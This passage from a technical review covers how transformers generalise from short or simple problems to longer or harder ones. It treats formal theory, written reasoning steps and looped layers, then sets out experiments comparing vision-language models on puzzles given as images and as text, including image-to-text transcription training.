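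A precise language also lets us prove that a task has no program. In the proof, one person sees the first half of an input, which is N symbols long, and another sees the second half. For the transformers that the theorem covers, the first person can send a message of about C log N bits, where C does not depend on N, and the second can then work out everything the network computes in the second half. Copying an arbitrary string of 1,000 binary digits takes 1,000 bits, while log₂ 1,000 is about 10. However large C is, a long enough string will exceed the limit, so no such transformer can copy arbitrary strings of every length. The same argument rules out adding n-digit numbers in the usual format for every n.

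Experiments supported the predictions. Huang, Yang and colleagues took 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks, found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four had none. Models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 tasks and failed on the four. One of the four tasks, deciding whether the last letter other than "e" is a "b", sounds trivial. All 17 tasks lie in TC⁰, so the older theory could not have distinguished them. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same split with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

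It is much less clear how far a given model will generalise. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can learn length-generalising transformers in general, and that for one restricted class of transformers, any algorithm needs training strings of exponential length. On this account, a model that handles three or even ten times its training length will still fail at some greater length, and a larger model or more data may not prevent this. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) calls the RASP-L conjecture and its C-RASP version the most generally predictive account so far, but notes that they make no quantitative predictions. The paper's own bounds are quantitative, but their constants are too large to be useful in practice for models trained at full numerical precision.

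### When the steps do not extend

If a model writes its steps, the sequence of steps also has to extend beyond the lengths seen in training. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) assumed a fixed vocabulary, standard positional encodings and the idealised learner described above. They proved that if a problem has written steps that can be expressed in C-RASP, and are therefore guaranteed to generalise in length, then the problem lies in TC⁰. Written steps thus lose their extra power if the model must also learn them from short examples. The theorem concerns lengths that grow without limit, so it does not rule out a model that generalises to twice its training length.

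Kraus and colleagues trace the difficulty to copying arbitrary text and finding the latest value of something that has changed many times. To help with copying, they give each item its own label, called a signpost, which does the same job as Zhou's letters. To help with finding the latest value, they have the model record changes instead of values. Suppose a switch starts at 0 and the model records each change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If there is one more change to 1 than to 0, the switch is now at 1. The model can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the latest entry. They prove that with both methods and an unlimited supply of labels, the learner can generalise on anything a computer can compute. A real model reads a limited amount of text, so it needs only a limited number of labels.

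The experiments trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems of up to length 30 and tested them on problems of up to length 60. On parity, recording changes let the models reach twice the training length, while ordinary written steps failed. On rearrangements of five objects, labels alone let them reach about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved results further. These scores come from the best three random seeds for each format, so they show what training can achieve more than what is typical. Labels also helped three pretrained models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that received only a few worked examples in the prompt. The gains were largest on the longest problems.

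#### Learning by gradient descent

Huang, Wen and colleagues proved a result about gradient descent rather than an idealised learner. Gradient descent is the procedure that trains these models by repeatedly adjusting the weights to lower the loss. Their result covers a transformer with one layer and no positional encoding. The task is to follow a chain of equations where each variable is the result of applying an action to the previous one. The model trains on short chains, writing out the value of each variable in turn, and learns to solve longer ones.

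How much longer the solvable chains can be than the training chains depends on the actions. In some tasks, exactly one action leads from any given value to any other. Addition modulo 6 is an example, since only adding 3 leads from 2 to 5. In this case, the model generalises from chains of constant length to chains of length $d^{c}$, where d is the greatest length in the setting and c is between 0 and 1. If d were 10,000 and c were one half, for example, that would be 100 steps. With rearrangements of five objects, however, 24 of the 120 possible actions move an object from second place to fifth. Many equations then look relevant to the current step, so attention spreads over them and the model generalises only to a constant multiple of its training length. Repeated training on the model's own solutions can double the solvable length at each round.

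This result covers a problem believed to lie outside TC⁰. The variable names in the equations explain the apparent conflict with Kraus's theorem. As Kraus and colleagues point out, the proof needs a growing supply of these names to serve as markers.

The lack of labels may also help explain why Ebrahimi's transformers did so badly. At twice the longest training length, they scored within a few percentage points of chance in every format, even when they wrote out every partial sum. Those sums came after the whole input and had no labels, so the model had to find each next number by its position. These transformers, based on GPT-2, also learn a separate vector for each position. The vectors for later positions stay untrained unless training shifts the examples, as Zhou's did, and this may account for some of the failure. Recurrent networks, which carry a running state from token to token, scored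 close to 100% in most settings when they gave each partial sum as the corresponding number arrived, but they also failed when they had to write all the sums at the end. The best way to write the steps therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

### When long reasoning does worse than a direct answer

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, asked which tasks benefit from reasoning traces, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compiled more than 23 million propositional logic statements, each with a machine-checkable proof or refutation. They trained one group of models to write the proof and then "true" or "false", and another to answer immediately. Both groups were fine-tuned on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested on statements with longer proofs.

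Whether writing proofs helped depended on the task's depth and breadth. Depth is the number of steps needed to settle a statement, and breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. Models that wrote proofs tended to do better on broad, shallow sets, such as the one with no restriction on the kind of statement, but did worse on narrow, deep ones. The deepest set came from the pigeonhole principle, which holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. Formal proofs of this principle can be exponentially long. On this set, a model with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points worse with proofs than without.

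Much of the drop in accuracy on deep problems seems to come from proofs that never end. Proof-writing models were less likely to judge a true statement false or a false one true, but on deep problems they often failed to reach an answer. A direct answer to a true-or-false question always has a fair chance of being right, so this test favours models that skip the reasoning. Correct answers also did not always come with valid proofs.

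Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a one-layer transformer trained on a much simpler task. The symbols form B separate chains of D symbols each, and the model has to say whether one symbol leads to another. When the model answered directly, its accuracy on unseen distances fell in proportion to 1/B², but when it wrote out steps, accuracy did not fall as B grew. However, to handle chains twice as long, the model needed twice the width when answering directly and four times the width when writing steps, because the relevant symbol was harder to pick out of a longer text. This mechanism differs from the one behind the endless proofs, so the result supports the general pattern but does not explain the behaviour of the larger models.

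All of the larger models learned from fixed, formal proofs, so models that shape their own reasoning through reinforcement learning could behave differently. Still, the experiments show that a problem having many steps is not reason enough to write them all out, because each added line is another chance to make a mistake.

### Repeating layers instead of writing steps

A looped transformer gets more computation by running the same layers again, which restores the adjustable setting m of the maze networks. It needs no written solutions for training, because the intermediate results stay inside the network.

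Liang and colleagues examined two existing designs that run the same three layers repeatedly. One task resembles following a chain of relations through a database, such as from a person to their employer, to the employer's founder, to the founder's birthplace. The models trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens and saw only the final answers. The first design, which they call MR-Loop, adds the original input back in at every pass and ties the number of passes to the input's length. It stores the current entity at the equals sign that ends the input, and its attention moves to the next relation with each pass. On inputs of 15 tokens, the researchers could still read the correct intermediate entity from that position every time. The other design, DR-Loop, takes in the input once and trains with varying numbers of passes. It moves the entity from one relation's position to the next.

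Both designs break down on much longer chains. On 30-token inputs, MR-Loop got the next step right only 5.5% of the time over a stretch beyond the training length. When the researchers replaced the state stored at the equals sign with the state from the same point in a 20-token run, next-step accuracy rose to 83.6%. The relations were still usable, but the stored state had deteriorated. In DR-Loop, on chains of 29 relations, the peak probability of the correct entity fell from 0.98 at the fifth relation to 0.71 at the sixteenth. Neither design reliably recovered from mistakes, so the product formula for compounding error applies well here.

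A looped transformer can also generalise without carrying out every step. In another task, the model repeatedly multiplies a number by a given value, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. When the modulus is 50, multiplying by 10 in one step and by 5 in the next always gives 6, whatever the starting number, so the model can ignore everything before those two steps. With a prime modulus, multiplying by a nonzero value never loses information in this way. MR-Loop generalised for every composite modulus tested but for only one of the primes, 11. In some of the successful cases, Liang and colleagues found only weak traces of the earlier intermediate values. A right answer on a longer problem therefore does not show that the model has learned the intended procedure.

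### New combinations of known steps

Written steps can also help when a problem is no longer than the training problems but combines their parts in a new way. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks made of T operations in sequence, with D choices for each. One example is to translate a word from English into French, then into German, then back into French, where each operation is a choice of language. There are Dᵀ possible tasks. They proved that a learner can master all of them, with a failure probability of at most 2%, after training on a random sample of

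$$n\ge D\ln(100\,DT)$$

tasks. With D = 15 and T = 7, that is 139 training tasks out of about 171 million.

So few tasks are enough because the learner has to see every choice at every place in the sequence, but not every combination of choices. There are DT pairs of a choice and a place. The probability that n random tasks all miss a particular pair is at most e^(−n/D), so the probability of missing at least one pair is at most DT·e^(−n/D). Setting this bound to 1% gives the number above.

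The proof assumes that the training tasks are a uniform random sample, with unlimited examples of each, and that different choices lead to measurably different outputs, so the learner can tell them apart. It also assumes that the learner receives some worked examples of the new task at test time, from which it works out the operations. The learner is a purpose-built statistical procedure, not a transformer.

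Transformers came close to the predicted numbers in experiments. In one version of parity, only a hidden subset of the digits counts, and each possible subset is a separate task. With 15 digits of which 7 count, there are 6,435 tasks. After training on 122 of these tasks, a transformer that wrote the running parity after each hidden digit scored above 95% on tasks it had not seen. Without written steps, each task is a single operation, one of thousands, and the tasks share no parts that a model could learn. In a smaller version with 45 tasks, models without steps stayed only slightly above chance no matter how many tasks they trained on.

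Random sampling of the training tasks matters a great deal. In tasks with three hidden digits out of 10, Abedsoltan and colleagues left out every training task in which digits 4 and 6 were both hidden. The model still scored 96.2% on those tasks. They then left out every task in which digit 5 was the second of the three hidden digits. Accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing. The training data included digit 5 in other positions, but what the model learned from them did not carry over to the second position.

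Every training task already has as many operations as the test tasks, so this result concerns recombining operations rather than handling more of them. It is therefore compatible with the limited gains on OMEGA, where models had practised each skill only separately. Longer sequences also require more training tasks than the theorem suggests. In the translation experiments, the number needed grew in proportion to T rather than to its logarithm, which Abedsoltan and colleagues think may be due to errors accumulating from one translation to the next.

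## The same puzzle given as text and as an image

Writing out steps can help a model generalise from short text problems to longer ones. When the problem is a picture, the model also has to find the right part of the image at every step. Park and colleagues designed their study to measure how much this hurts performance on harder puzzles. Each puzzle has an image version and a text version. For a table, the text version is its LaTeX typesetting code. A single script generates the image, the text, the solution steps and the answer. Models trained on images and models trained on text therefore learn to write the same solutions, so a difference between them on hard puzzles must come from the form of the question.

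However, the two forms are not equally easy for the model to use. The table images spell out each digit as a word, such as EIGHT, while the LaTeX code uses the numeral. In the Visual Analogy puzzle, the text lists the shapes, colours and sizes in each panel without matching them up, so nobody could redraw the panel from it, but it spares the model from having to extract those lists from the image. Part of any difference in accuracy between the two forms may therefore come from the text making the puzzle easier rather than from weak vision.

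### Four puzzles, each with a simple and a hard version

| Puzzle | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive Table Readout | 5–10 cells | 25–30 cells |
| Table Readout | 1–4 straight segments, 12 cells on average | more than 4 segments, 35 cells on average |
| Grid Navigation | 1–2 objects, 1 type of obstacle, 10–25 search steps | 2–5 objects, 3–5 types of obstacle, 26–60 search steps |
| Visual Analogy | one attribute throughout, familiar combinations | different attributes, combinations held out of training |

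In Consecutive Table Readout, the model is given a table of numbers and must read out every entry from a start cell to an end cell, row by row. A fixed rule determines the next cell, so the task requires no choice of path. This puzzle also has a medium version with 15 to 20 cells.

Table Readout has no fixed rule. A coloured path winds through a table of 8 to 12 rows and columns, and the model must read the numbers along it. Simple paths spiral or snake back and forth, while hard paths join such patterns.

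In Grid Navigation, the model has to get from a start cell to an end cell, collecting every object and avoiding the obstacles. The objects are symbols such as hearts, crowns and anchors, and the obstacles are dots, crosses, squares, triangles and plus signs. The written solution is a depth-first search. It moves towards the nearest uncollected object, or towards the end cell once it has them all, and goes back a step whenever it gets stuck.

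Visual Analogy shows two example rows of three panels each, then a third row with two panels and a gap. The model fills the gap from four options. In each example, some attribute of the third panel follows from the first two by a logical relation. In one simple puzzle, the first panel has shapes at positions A and B, the second at B and C, and the third only at B. The relation is AND, because the third panel keeps only what the first two share. With OR, it would contain everything found in either panel, and with XOR, only what appears in exactly one of them. In the fourth relation, progression, a value keeps rising or keeps falling. Each wrong option fits some other relation, so the model has to find the one used in the examples.

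In a simple analogy, the relation applies to the same attribute in both examples and in the question. In a hard one, it may apply to line colour in one row and to shape position in another. The hard puzzles also pair attributes and relations in ways that never occur in training, such as XOR with shape size. They are no longer than the simple ones, so this puzzle tests new combinations, whereas Consecutive Table Readout tests only length generalisation.

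### The model and the scoring

Park's group adapted their model, Eagle-X2-Llama3-8B, from the Eagle family of vision-language models. They first trained it on about 2.4 million general examples of images with text. In the main experiments, they then fine-tuned all its weights on one type of puzzle at a time, with up to 240,000 examples.

The scoring gives no partial credit. On the table puzzles, the model must list every number in the right order. On Grid Navigation, a program follows the model's moves and checks that they reach the end cell with all the objects and without hitting an obstacle. On Visual Analogy, the model must pick the right option and also name the pattern in both examples and in every option, so guessing among the four options gains it almost nothing.

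On the table puzzles, the model writes the numbers twice, once in the steps and again in the final answer. Park and colleagues report whichever list scores better. For hard instances of Consecutive Table Readout, this was the list in the steps. The final answers, which a user would normally look at, did not generalise in the same way.

### What training on simple puzzles achieved

After training on 80,000 simple text examples of Consecutive Table Readout, the model read 80% of the hard tables correctly when it received them as text. When both training and testing used images, it read only 20% correctly.

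These scores depend on when training stops. The text-trained model made two passes over its examples and the image-trained model made three, because those numbers gave the best results on hard tables. A third pass over the text sharply lowered the score on hard tables. A developer with only simple tables could not have known to stop after two.

The formula for compounding errors turns the two scores into an accuracy per cell. For a run of 30 cells, and if errors are independent,

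$$0.80^{1/30}\approx 0.993\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.20^{1/30}\approx 0.948$$

The text-trained model then makes about one mistake in 135 cells, while the image-trained model makes about one in 19, an error rate about seven times as high.

Errors on the related Table Readout task were not independent. In the wrong outputs, Park and colleagues found that models often left the coloured path, headed straight for the end cell and rejoined the path further along, skipping about 15 cells on average. Long paths also made even the first steps less reliable. Across models trained in several ways, 56% of the wrong outputs contained an error before the twelfth number, although the same models were almost perfect on simple paths, which have about 12 cells.

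The gap between 80% and 20% also depends on the model. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL. After training on simple text, it read only 1% of the medium tables given as text, and after training on simple images, it read none of those given as images. A text-image gap can appear only if the model generalises in text.

On the other three puzzles, Eagle-X2-Llama3-8B did not generalise well. When trained only on simple examples, it never scored above 25% on hard puzzles, in either text or image form. The Qwen models did little better. Their best score from simple examples alone was 29%, on hard grids given as images.

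Visual Analogy was the most extreme case. Models trained on 120,000 simple examples, as either text or images, scored 0% on hard puzzles. An easier variant still tests unfamiliar combinations of attribute and relation, but uses a single attribute throughout each puzzle. On this variant, the text-trained model scored 46% on hard puzzles and the image-trained model 36%. The models could therefore handle some unfamiliar combinations, and the 0% scores seem to have resulted from the need to switch attributes within a puzzle.

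### Colours, digits and the wording of the steps

Image scores were very sensitive to how the puzzles were drawn. On tables with 15 to 20 cells, an image-trained model's score varied between 30% and 70% depending only on the highlight colour, for example purple or yellow. By the same formula for independent errors, that is roughly a threefold difference in the error rate per cell, which is smaller than the sevenfold difference between images and text but still too large to ignore. A single image score therefore reflects both the model and the drawing style, and the exact size of a text-image gap means little unless it is measured across several styles.

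The model also often confused the numerals 7 with 9 and 0 with 8, so the images spell digits as words, which largely removed the confusion. Without this change, many failures on long tables would have come from misreading a character rather than from failing to follow a path.

The format of the solution steps mattered at least as much. In the first version for the tables, the steps listed only the numbers along the path, and models trained on images did poorly. Park and colleagues then had each step give the cell's value along with its row and column numbers and names, and performance on images improved substantially. Each step in the new format records the model's position in the table, so the next step can start from that written record.

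The effect is clearest in an early version of Grid Navigation, which had a start cell, an end cell and red cells as obstacles. Each step in its solutions gave only the current cell and the next action, such as "right", "down" or "backtrack", and included no reason for backtracking. When trained on images, the model learned the answer format and learned to move towards the end cell, but it ignored the obstacles. When trained on text with the same terse solutions, it reached 100% accuracy on simple grids.

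The researchers then wrote out every direction the search considered at each cell, with the reason for taking or rejecting it. With this change, the model generalised almost perfectly to hard grids in both text and images, whichever kind of simple training it received. Once it had learned to check each neighbouring cell in turn, it could complete a longer search by repeating the same checks.

This success made the puzzle useless for comparing training methods, so Park and colleagues replaced it with the present version, which has several objects and types of obstacle. The 25% ceiling therefore comes from puzzles that the researchers kept partly because simple training did not already solve them. It shows that simple training fails on some puzzles, but it can't be used to estimate how common such puzzles are.

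### When shorter solutions generalise better

If the table and grid puzzles suggest that image problems need detailed written steps, a study of mazes points the other way. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which at first solved fewer than 10% of mazes with 4×4 cells. They fine-tuned copies of it on 8,000 solutions in one of four styles:

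- a narrated walk through the maze in compass directions;
- a narration with image coordinates, including wrong turns and their correction;
- a narration during which software draws each attempted route on the maze and returns the new image to the model;
- the bare list of cells on the correct path.

Each copy then went through reinforcement learning on another 20,000 mazes, with a reward for any valid path.

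Models trained on mazes of 4×4 to 6×6 cells reached 100% accuracy on those sizes with all four styles. Those that drew the routes needed about half as many reinforcement learning steps to do so as those that used compass directions, but were no more accurate on 7×7 mazes at the end of training. Models that gave the bare path started with a higher score than those that narrated coordinates, and learned faster than those that used either coordinates or drawings.

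Du and colleagues compared the bare path with the drawn routes in two further tests. In one, the models were trained only on 6×6 mazes and tested on 7×7 ones. In the other, they were fine-tuned on sizes up to 6×6, trained with reinforcement learning on 7×7 to 9×9, and tested on 10×10. The models that used the bare path generalised better in both tests, while those that used drawings stopped improving after about 800 steps.

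Training with bare answers also worked on other tasks. Accuracy rose from 20% to 90.3% on FrozenLake, where the model must cross a grid without falling into holes, and from 0% to 75.6% on nine-piece jigsaws. Each task used one size for both training and testing, so these results don't show whether the skill extends to harder instances. On V*, a benchmark of visual search in photographs, reinforcement learning raised the score from 72.3% to 83.3% when the model could crop the image as it reasoned, and to 85.9% when it answered directly.

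The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A bare path through a maze is still a step-by-step solution, since it names every cell in order. The table solutions that failed on images gave the numbers without their positions, and the successful ones added the positions. The long solutions also differ, because Park's script wrote an exact, cell-by-cell record of a search, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the maze narrations under instructions to be "verbose and thorough" and, in two of the three styles, to act out wrong turns. The maze study did not include a complete record of every wall the search checked.

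Reinforcement learning is probably the larger difference. Du's models could try routes and learn from which ones worked, so they needed the solutions only as a starting point. Park's models learned only from the solutions, and when those left out the reason for turning back, no later stage could supply it. The maze tests were also easier, at least in size. A 7×7 maze has about a third more cells than a 6×6 one, while hard paths in Table Readout are almost three times as long as simple ones. Length itself therefore seems to matter less than whether each step records the position and, in models that learn only by imitation, the reason for the move.

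### How commercial models do on such puzzles

Park and colleagues also tested leading models of 2024 on their image puzzles, without training them on the puzzles and with looser scoring. On Table Readout, only the sum of the numbers had to be right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 30% of the simple tables right and GPT-4o got 19%. Both scored 0% on the hard tables and on Grid Navigation, even the simple version. On simple analogies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right option 35% of the time and GPT-4o 20%, where guessing would give 25%.

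Those results are now outdated. A year later, *SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 25 types of computer-generated visual puzzle. GPT-5 scored 51.1%, while people working without pencil and paper scored 75.8%. On the 17 types with a clear scale of difficulty, every model did worse on the harder instances. GPT-5 fell especially far behind people at measuring the length of a highlighted line on a tiled surface, a task much like following a coloured path through a table.

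In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), Rodríguez Salgado found that by April 2026 GPT-5.5 could solve 96 of 100 mazes from images. With its reasoning switched off, it solved 15. Larger mazes were still hard. Of ten with 20×20 cells, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the three that had no route, but found the shortest route in only one of the other seven. In two of its failures it ran out of output space, so they don't show that it misread the maze. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of the 100 smaller mazes as images and 90 as text.

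A more recent comparison found almost no such gap in two newer commercial models. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, gave seven models the same boards as images and as text. The boards were mazes and Sokoban puzzles. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and one wrong push can make the board unsolvable. The table shows the percentage of boards that three of the models solved when they had to write the whole plan at once.

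| Model | Sokoban, image | Sokoban, text | Maze, image | Maze, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 61.8 | 66.2 | 89.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.2 | 80.0 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 1.3 | 8.9 | 13.8 | 48.9 |

GPT-6.1 even did better on mazes given as images than as text. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking still had a 35-point gap on mazes. Its gap on Sokoban looks smaller only because it could barely solve those boards in either form.

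Harder boards lowered scores in both forms. When the number of boxes rose from one to three, GPT-6.1 dropped from 78.7% to 45.3% on images and from 77.3% to 53.3% on text. For this model, adding boxes now lowers scores far more than switching from text to images does. None of these tests involved training a model on simple boards first, so they measure how well models solve such puzzles, not how well they generalise from simple examples.

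Puzzles whose rules the model has to discover remain much harder. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) placed models in mazes with working mechanisms and let them move about and see the results. Two recent frontier models solved 18 of 100 episodes, and neither solved any maze that contained a switch. The mazes had no text version, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the images.

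Drawing style matters even for a model with almost no overall gap. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 for the row and column of a marked cell in a maze. It was right 97.5% of the time on the standard boards, but only 43.3% on boards with flat colours and no grid lines.

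## Writing the image out as text before solving

Eagle-X2-Llama3-8B, trained on simple tables, read 80% of hard tables correctly from text and 20% from images. Park and colleagues tried to narrow this gap without hard examples by training the model to write out an image of a table as text before reading off the cells.

### What the model sees and what it has to predict

Take a small picture of a table with the columns May, June and July. The first row, Lamp, reads FOUR, SEVEN, TWO, and the second, Fan, reads NINE, ONE, FIVE. The highlighted run starts at SEVEN and ends at NINE, so the correct reading is 7, 2, 9. A script can turn this table into four pieces of training data:

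- the picture;
- the code, `Lamp & 4 & 7* & 2* \\ Fan & 9* & 1 & 5`, where an asterisk marks a highlighted cell;
- the steps, `1 2 Lamp June 7`, `1 3 Lamp July 2` and `2 1 Fan May 9`, which give each cell's row number, column number, names and value;
- the answer, which repeats 7, 2, 9 and adds the total, 18.

The training types arrange these pieces as follows, with the tokens that the loss is computed on in bold. Every example starts with the question text, which is excluded from the loss.

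| Training type | Token sequence |
|---|---|
| Text | code, **steps, answer** |
| Image | picture, **steps, answer** |
| Text+Image | the Text sequence and the Image sequence, as separate examples |
| Image-via-Text | picture, **a sentence beginning "Convert the image", code, steps, answer** |
| Mix | the Text, Image and Image-via-Text sequences, as separate examples |

Text+Image training includes both versions of the same table, but never in the same sequence, so the loss never directly rewards the model for matching a cell in the picture to its entry in the code. Image-via-Text training does. A model that ignored the picture could give each digit in the code a probability of only about 0.1, a loss of about 2.3 nats per digit. Once the model has written the code, the rest of the problem is much like a Text example, because the solution steps can use the numbers in the code.

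### Results on the table and analogy puzzles

On Consecutive Table Readout, Image-via-Text training raised accuracy on harder images more than training on text and images side by side did. But converting the image to text made outputs about three times as long, because the model has to copy out the whole table to read a few cells. Park and colleagues cut off outputs at 2,048 tokens, so a long transcription also leaves less room for the solution steps.

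Mix kept most of the gain without this drawback. Two thirds of its examples contain an image, and half of those go straight to the steps without transcribing it. Models trained on Mix also skip the transcription when tested on an image, although models from a later version of this training can still transcribe if prompted. On medium tables, Mix-trained models did nearly as well on images as text-trained models did on text. They still fell short on hard tables, though compounding errors alone would widen the gap somewhat on longer runs.

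The second test was Pattern-Heldout Visual Analogy, the easier analogy puzzle, which uses one attribute throughout. The table shows the percentage of hard puzzles solved after training on simple ones.

| Training examples | Text, tested on text | Image, tested on images | Mix, tested on images | Mix, tested on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 37.2 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 42.4 |
| 120,000 | 32.6 | 35.6 | 41.0 | 49.0 |
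| 240,000 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 39.8 |

The best image score was 41.0% with Mix training and 35.6% with Image training. This difference could be chance if each model was tested on 500 puzzles, the number Park and colleagues used in other tests of Visual Analogy. But Mix was ahead at all three data sizes, by 5.4 to 8 points, so a small real gain is likely.

At every data size, text-trained models scored 0% on images and image-trained models scored 0% on text. What a model learned in one form didn't help it with the other unless training included both. The comparison leaves out Text+Image training, so it can't show whether Mix did better because of the conversion or because it combined the two forms.

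The text version of this puzzle is incomplete, so conversion can be useful even when the text leaves out part of the picture. However, training still requires some correct text for every image, which a script can supply for puzzles but nobody has for most photographs. *Visionary-R1* (2025) avoids this requirement by using reinforcement learning, which needs only images, questions and answers. The model writes a caption, then its reasoning, then an answer, and it earns an extra reward if its language model can answer the question from the caption alone. The method aims to stop the model from taking shortcuts, so it is not itself a test of simple-to-hard generalisation.

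### A link to a skill the model has in text

Park and colleagues explain these results as a transfer of reasoning from text to images. On Consecutive Table Readout, the model already generalises to longer runs when it reads the table as text. Transcribing the image lets the model apply that skill to pictures. With enough examples of both kinds, it can also do this without writing the transcription out.

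The early version of Grid Navigation, which used terse solutions, fits this account. The model had learned to avoid obstacles from text training but not from image training, yet with Mix it reached 100% accuracy on simple image grids. Mix apparently let the model apply the rule to images. Because the gain was on simple grids, it shows transfer from text to images but not generalisation to harder instances.

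The explanation also predicts that conversion will not help if the text skill fails on hard problems. Eagle-X2-Llama3-8B fits this prediction on the main versions of Table Readout, Grid Navigation and Visual Analogy, where its text skill was weak and Mix did not improve its performance on hard images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that can't solve the hard puzzles even in text would fail on images however it had learned to read them.

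#### Support from other kinds of transfer

Length generalisation can transfer from one text task to another. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, but the models failed on longer numbers. They then trained the same kind of model on two related tasks as well, with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. These models could add numbers much longer than 16 digits, often as long as those they could handle in the related tasks. Training on an unrelated task, copying the first number, did not have this effect, so exposure to longer inputs was not enough.

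Cai and colleagues also found that transfer was greater when both tasks relied on the same attention heads, the units that compute attention within a layer. Such sharing could explain how a model applies a skill learned on text to images without first transcribing them. The parallel is loose, though. Transfer in these experiments varied a great deal between random seeds, and length generalisation transferred from a task that had been trained on longer problems, whereas the text examples in Mix are as short as the image examples.

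*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) provides further evidence that the two forms need an explicit link. The task is to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing, given either the picture or the program that draws it. The program lists the lines in shuffled order, so a model has to work out which lines belong together. Vision-language models from the Qwen and Mistral families did far better with the picture than with the program. With the program alone, they did no better than the language models they were built from. Ordinary training on images and questions had taught them to use pictures without changing how they handled text that describes a picture.

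Singh and colleagues then trained a copy of a model to produce, from the program alone, the internal vectors that the original computed when it had the picture. The training included no counting questions, but the copy got better at counting shapes from the program, even for drawings more complex than any it had trained on. The benefit runs from pictures to text, the reverse of Park's case, and the model learns to match internal vectors instead of writing a transcription. In both studies, training a direct link between pictures and text on small examples also helped on larger ones.

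### Repetition, extra tokens and reading practice

The training types differ in more than whether they include conversion, so something else could explain the results, such as the number of different tables or how often the model saw them. Four of the types are matched on both the number of different tables and the total number of examples, which Park and colleagues calculate by counting every showing. With a total of 120,000, each of the four covers 40,000 tables. Mix shows each table once in each of its three forms, Image-via-Text and Image training each make three passes over the tables, and Text+Image makes one and a half passes over the tables in two forms each.

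Only Text training differs, with two passes over 60,000 tables. Park and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the training types at equal numbers of distinct tables instead of equal totals. They had also chosen the number of passes that worked best for Text and for Image training, which should favour those types over Mix.

Neither comparison equalises the number of tokens that carry loss. If Image-via-Text outputs are three times as long as direct ones, an average Mix example has about 1.7 times as many of these tokens as an average Text+Image example. Extra tokens do not seem valuable in themselves. The loss is averaged over tokens, so a long transcription reduces the weight of each token in the solution. A third pass over the image examples improved hard scores only slightly, and a third pass over the text examples did harm, but repeating old examples is not the same as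 adding new tokens to each one. A better control would have the model write something equally long but less useful, such as the code of an unrelated table supplied with the question.

The content of the extra tokens may matter more than their number. To transcribe a table, the model has to read every cell from the picture, row by row and from left to right. Consecutive Table Readout requires nearly the same thing, but for fewer cells. Tables in the related Table Readout puzzle have at least 64 cells. If tables in Consecutive Table Readout are similar in size, an example with a run of only 5 to 10 cells still trains the model to read 64 or more from the picture. Image-via-Text training would then include long readouts from images, so its results would not strictly be simple-to-hard generalisation.

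The findings on addition give this idea some support, since there too, training on a longer related task helped models handle longer examples of a shorter one. But Cai and colleagues found that transfer worked best when the longer task was no more than about twice the length of the shorter one, and here it would be at least six times as long. Reading practice also can't explain the gain on Pattern-Heldout Visual Analogy, where hard puzzles are no longer than simple ones.

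### When the text skill seems to be missing

The explanation based on an existing text skill does not easily account for the results of a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table below gives its scores after training on simple examples only. The text-trained model was tested on text and the others on images. The Consecutive Table Readout scores are for medium tables after 30,000 training examples, and the scores for the other puzzles are for hard instances after 60,000.

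| Training type | Consecutive Table Readout | Table Readout | Grid Navigation | Visual Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Image | 0 | 17 | 29 | 0 |
| Text+Image | 4 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Image-via-Text | 36 | 13 | 18 | 0 |
| Mix | 52 | 17 | 12 | 0 |

In the last three columns, as with Eagle-X2-Llama3-8B, conversion brought no clear benefit where text training had failed. The first column is an exception because the model could not read medium tables as text after text-only training, yet it read 52% of them from images after training on Mix. Transfer from an existing text skill does not obviously explain this result.

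The column does count against the idea that more supervised tokens are the cause. Mix has fewer of them per example than Image-via-Text and scored higher. (The smaller 3B model, which failed on medium tables whatever its training, scored no more than 3% with any of these types.)

One possible answer is that text-only training damaged a text skill the model already had. A low score after training doesn't show what the model could have done with different training. On Table Readout, the same model scored 22% on hard text after 30,000 text examples and 2% after 60,000. If narrow training on short text runs can hurt performance on longer ones this quickly, a more varied mixture might protect the skill. Park and colleagues give no text score for the Mix-trained Qwen model on medium tables, which would be the most direct check.

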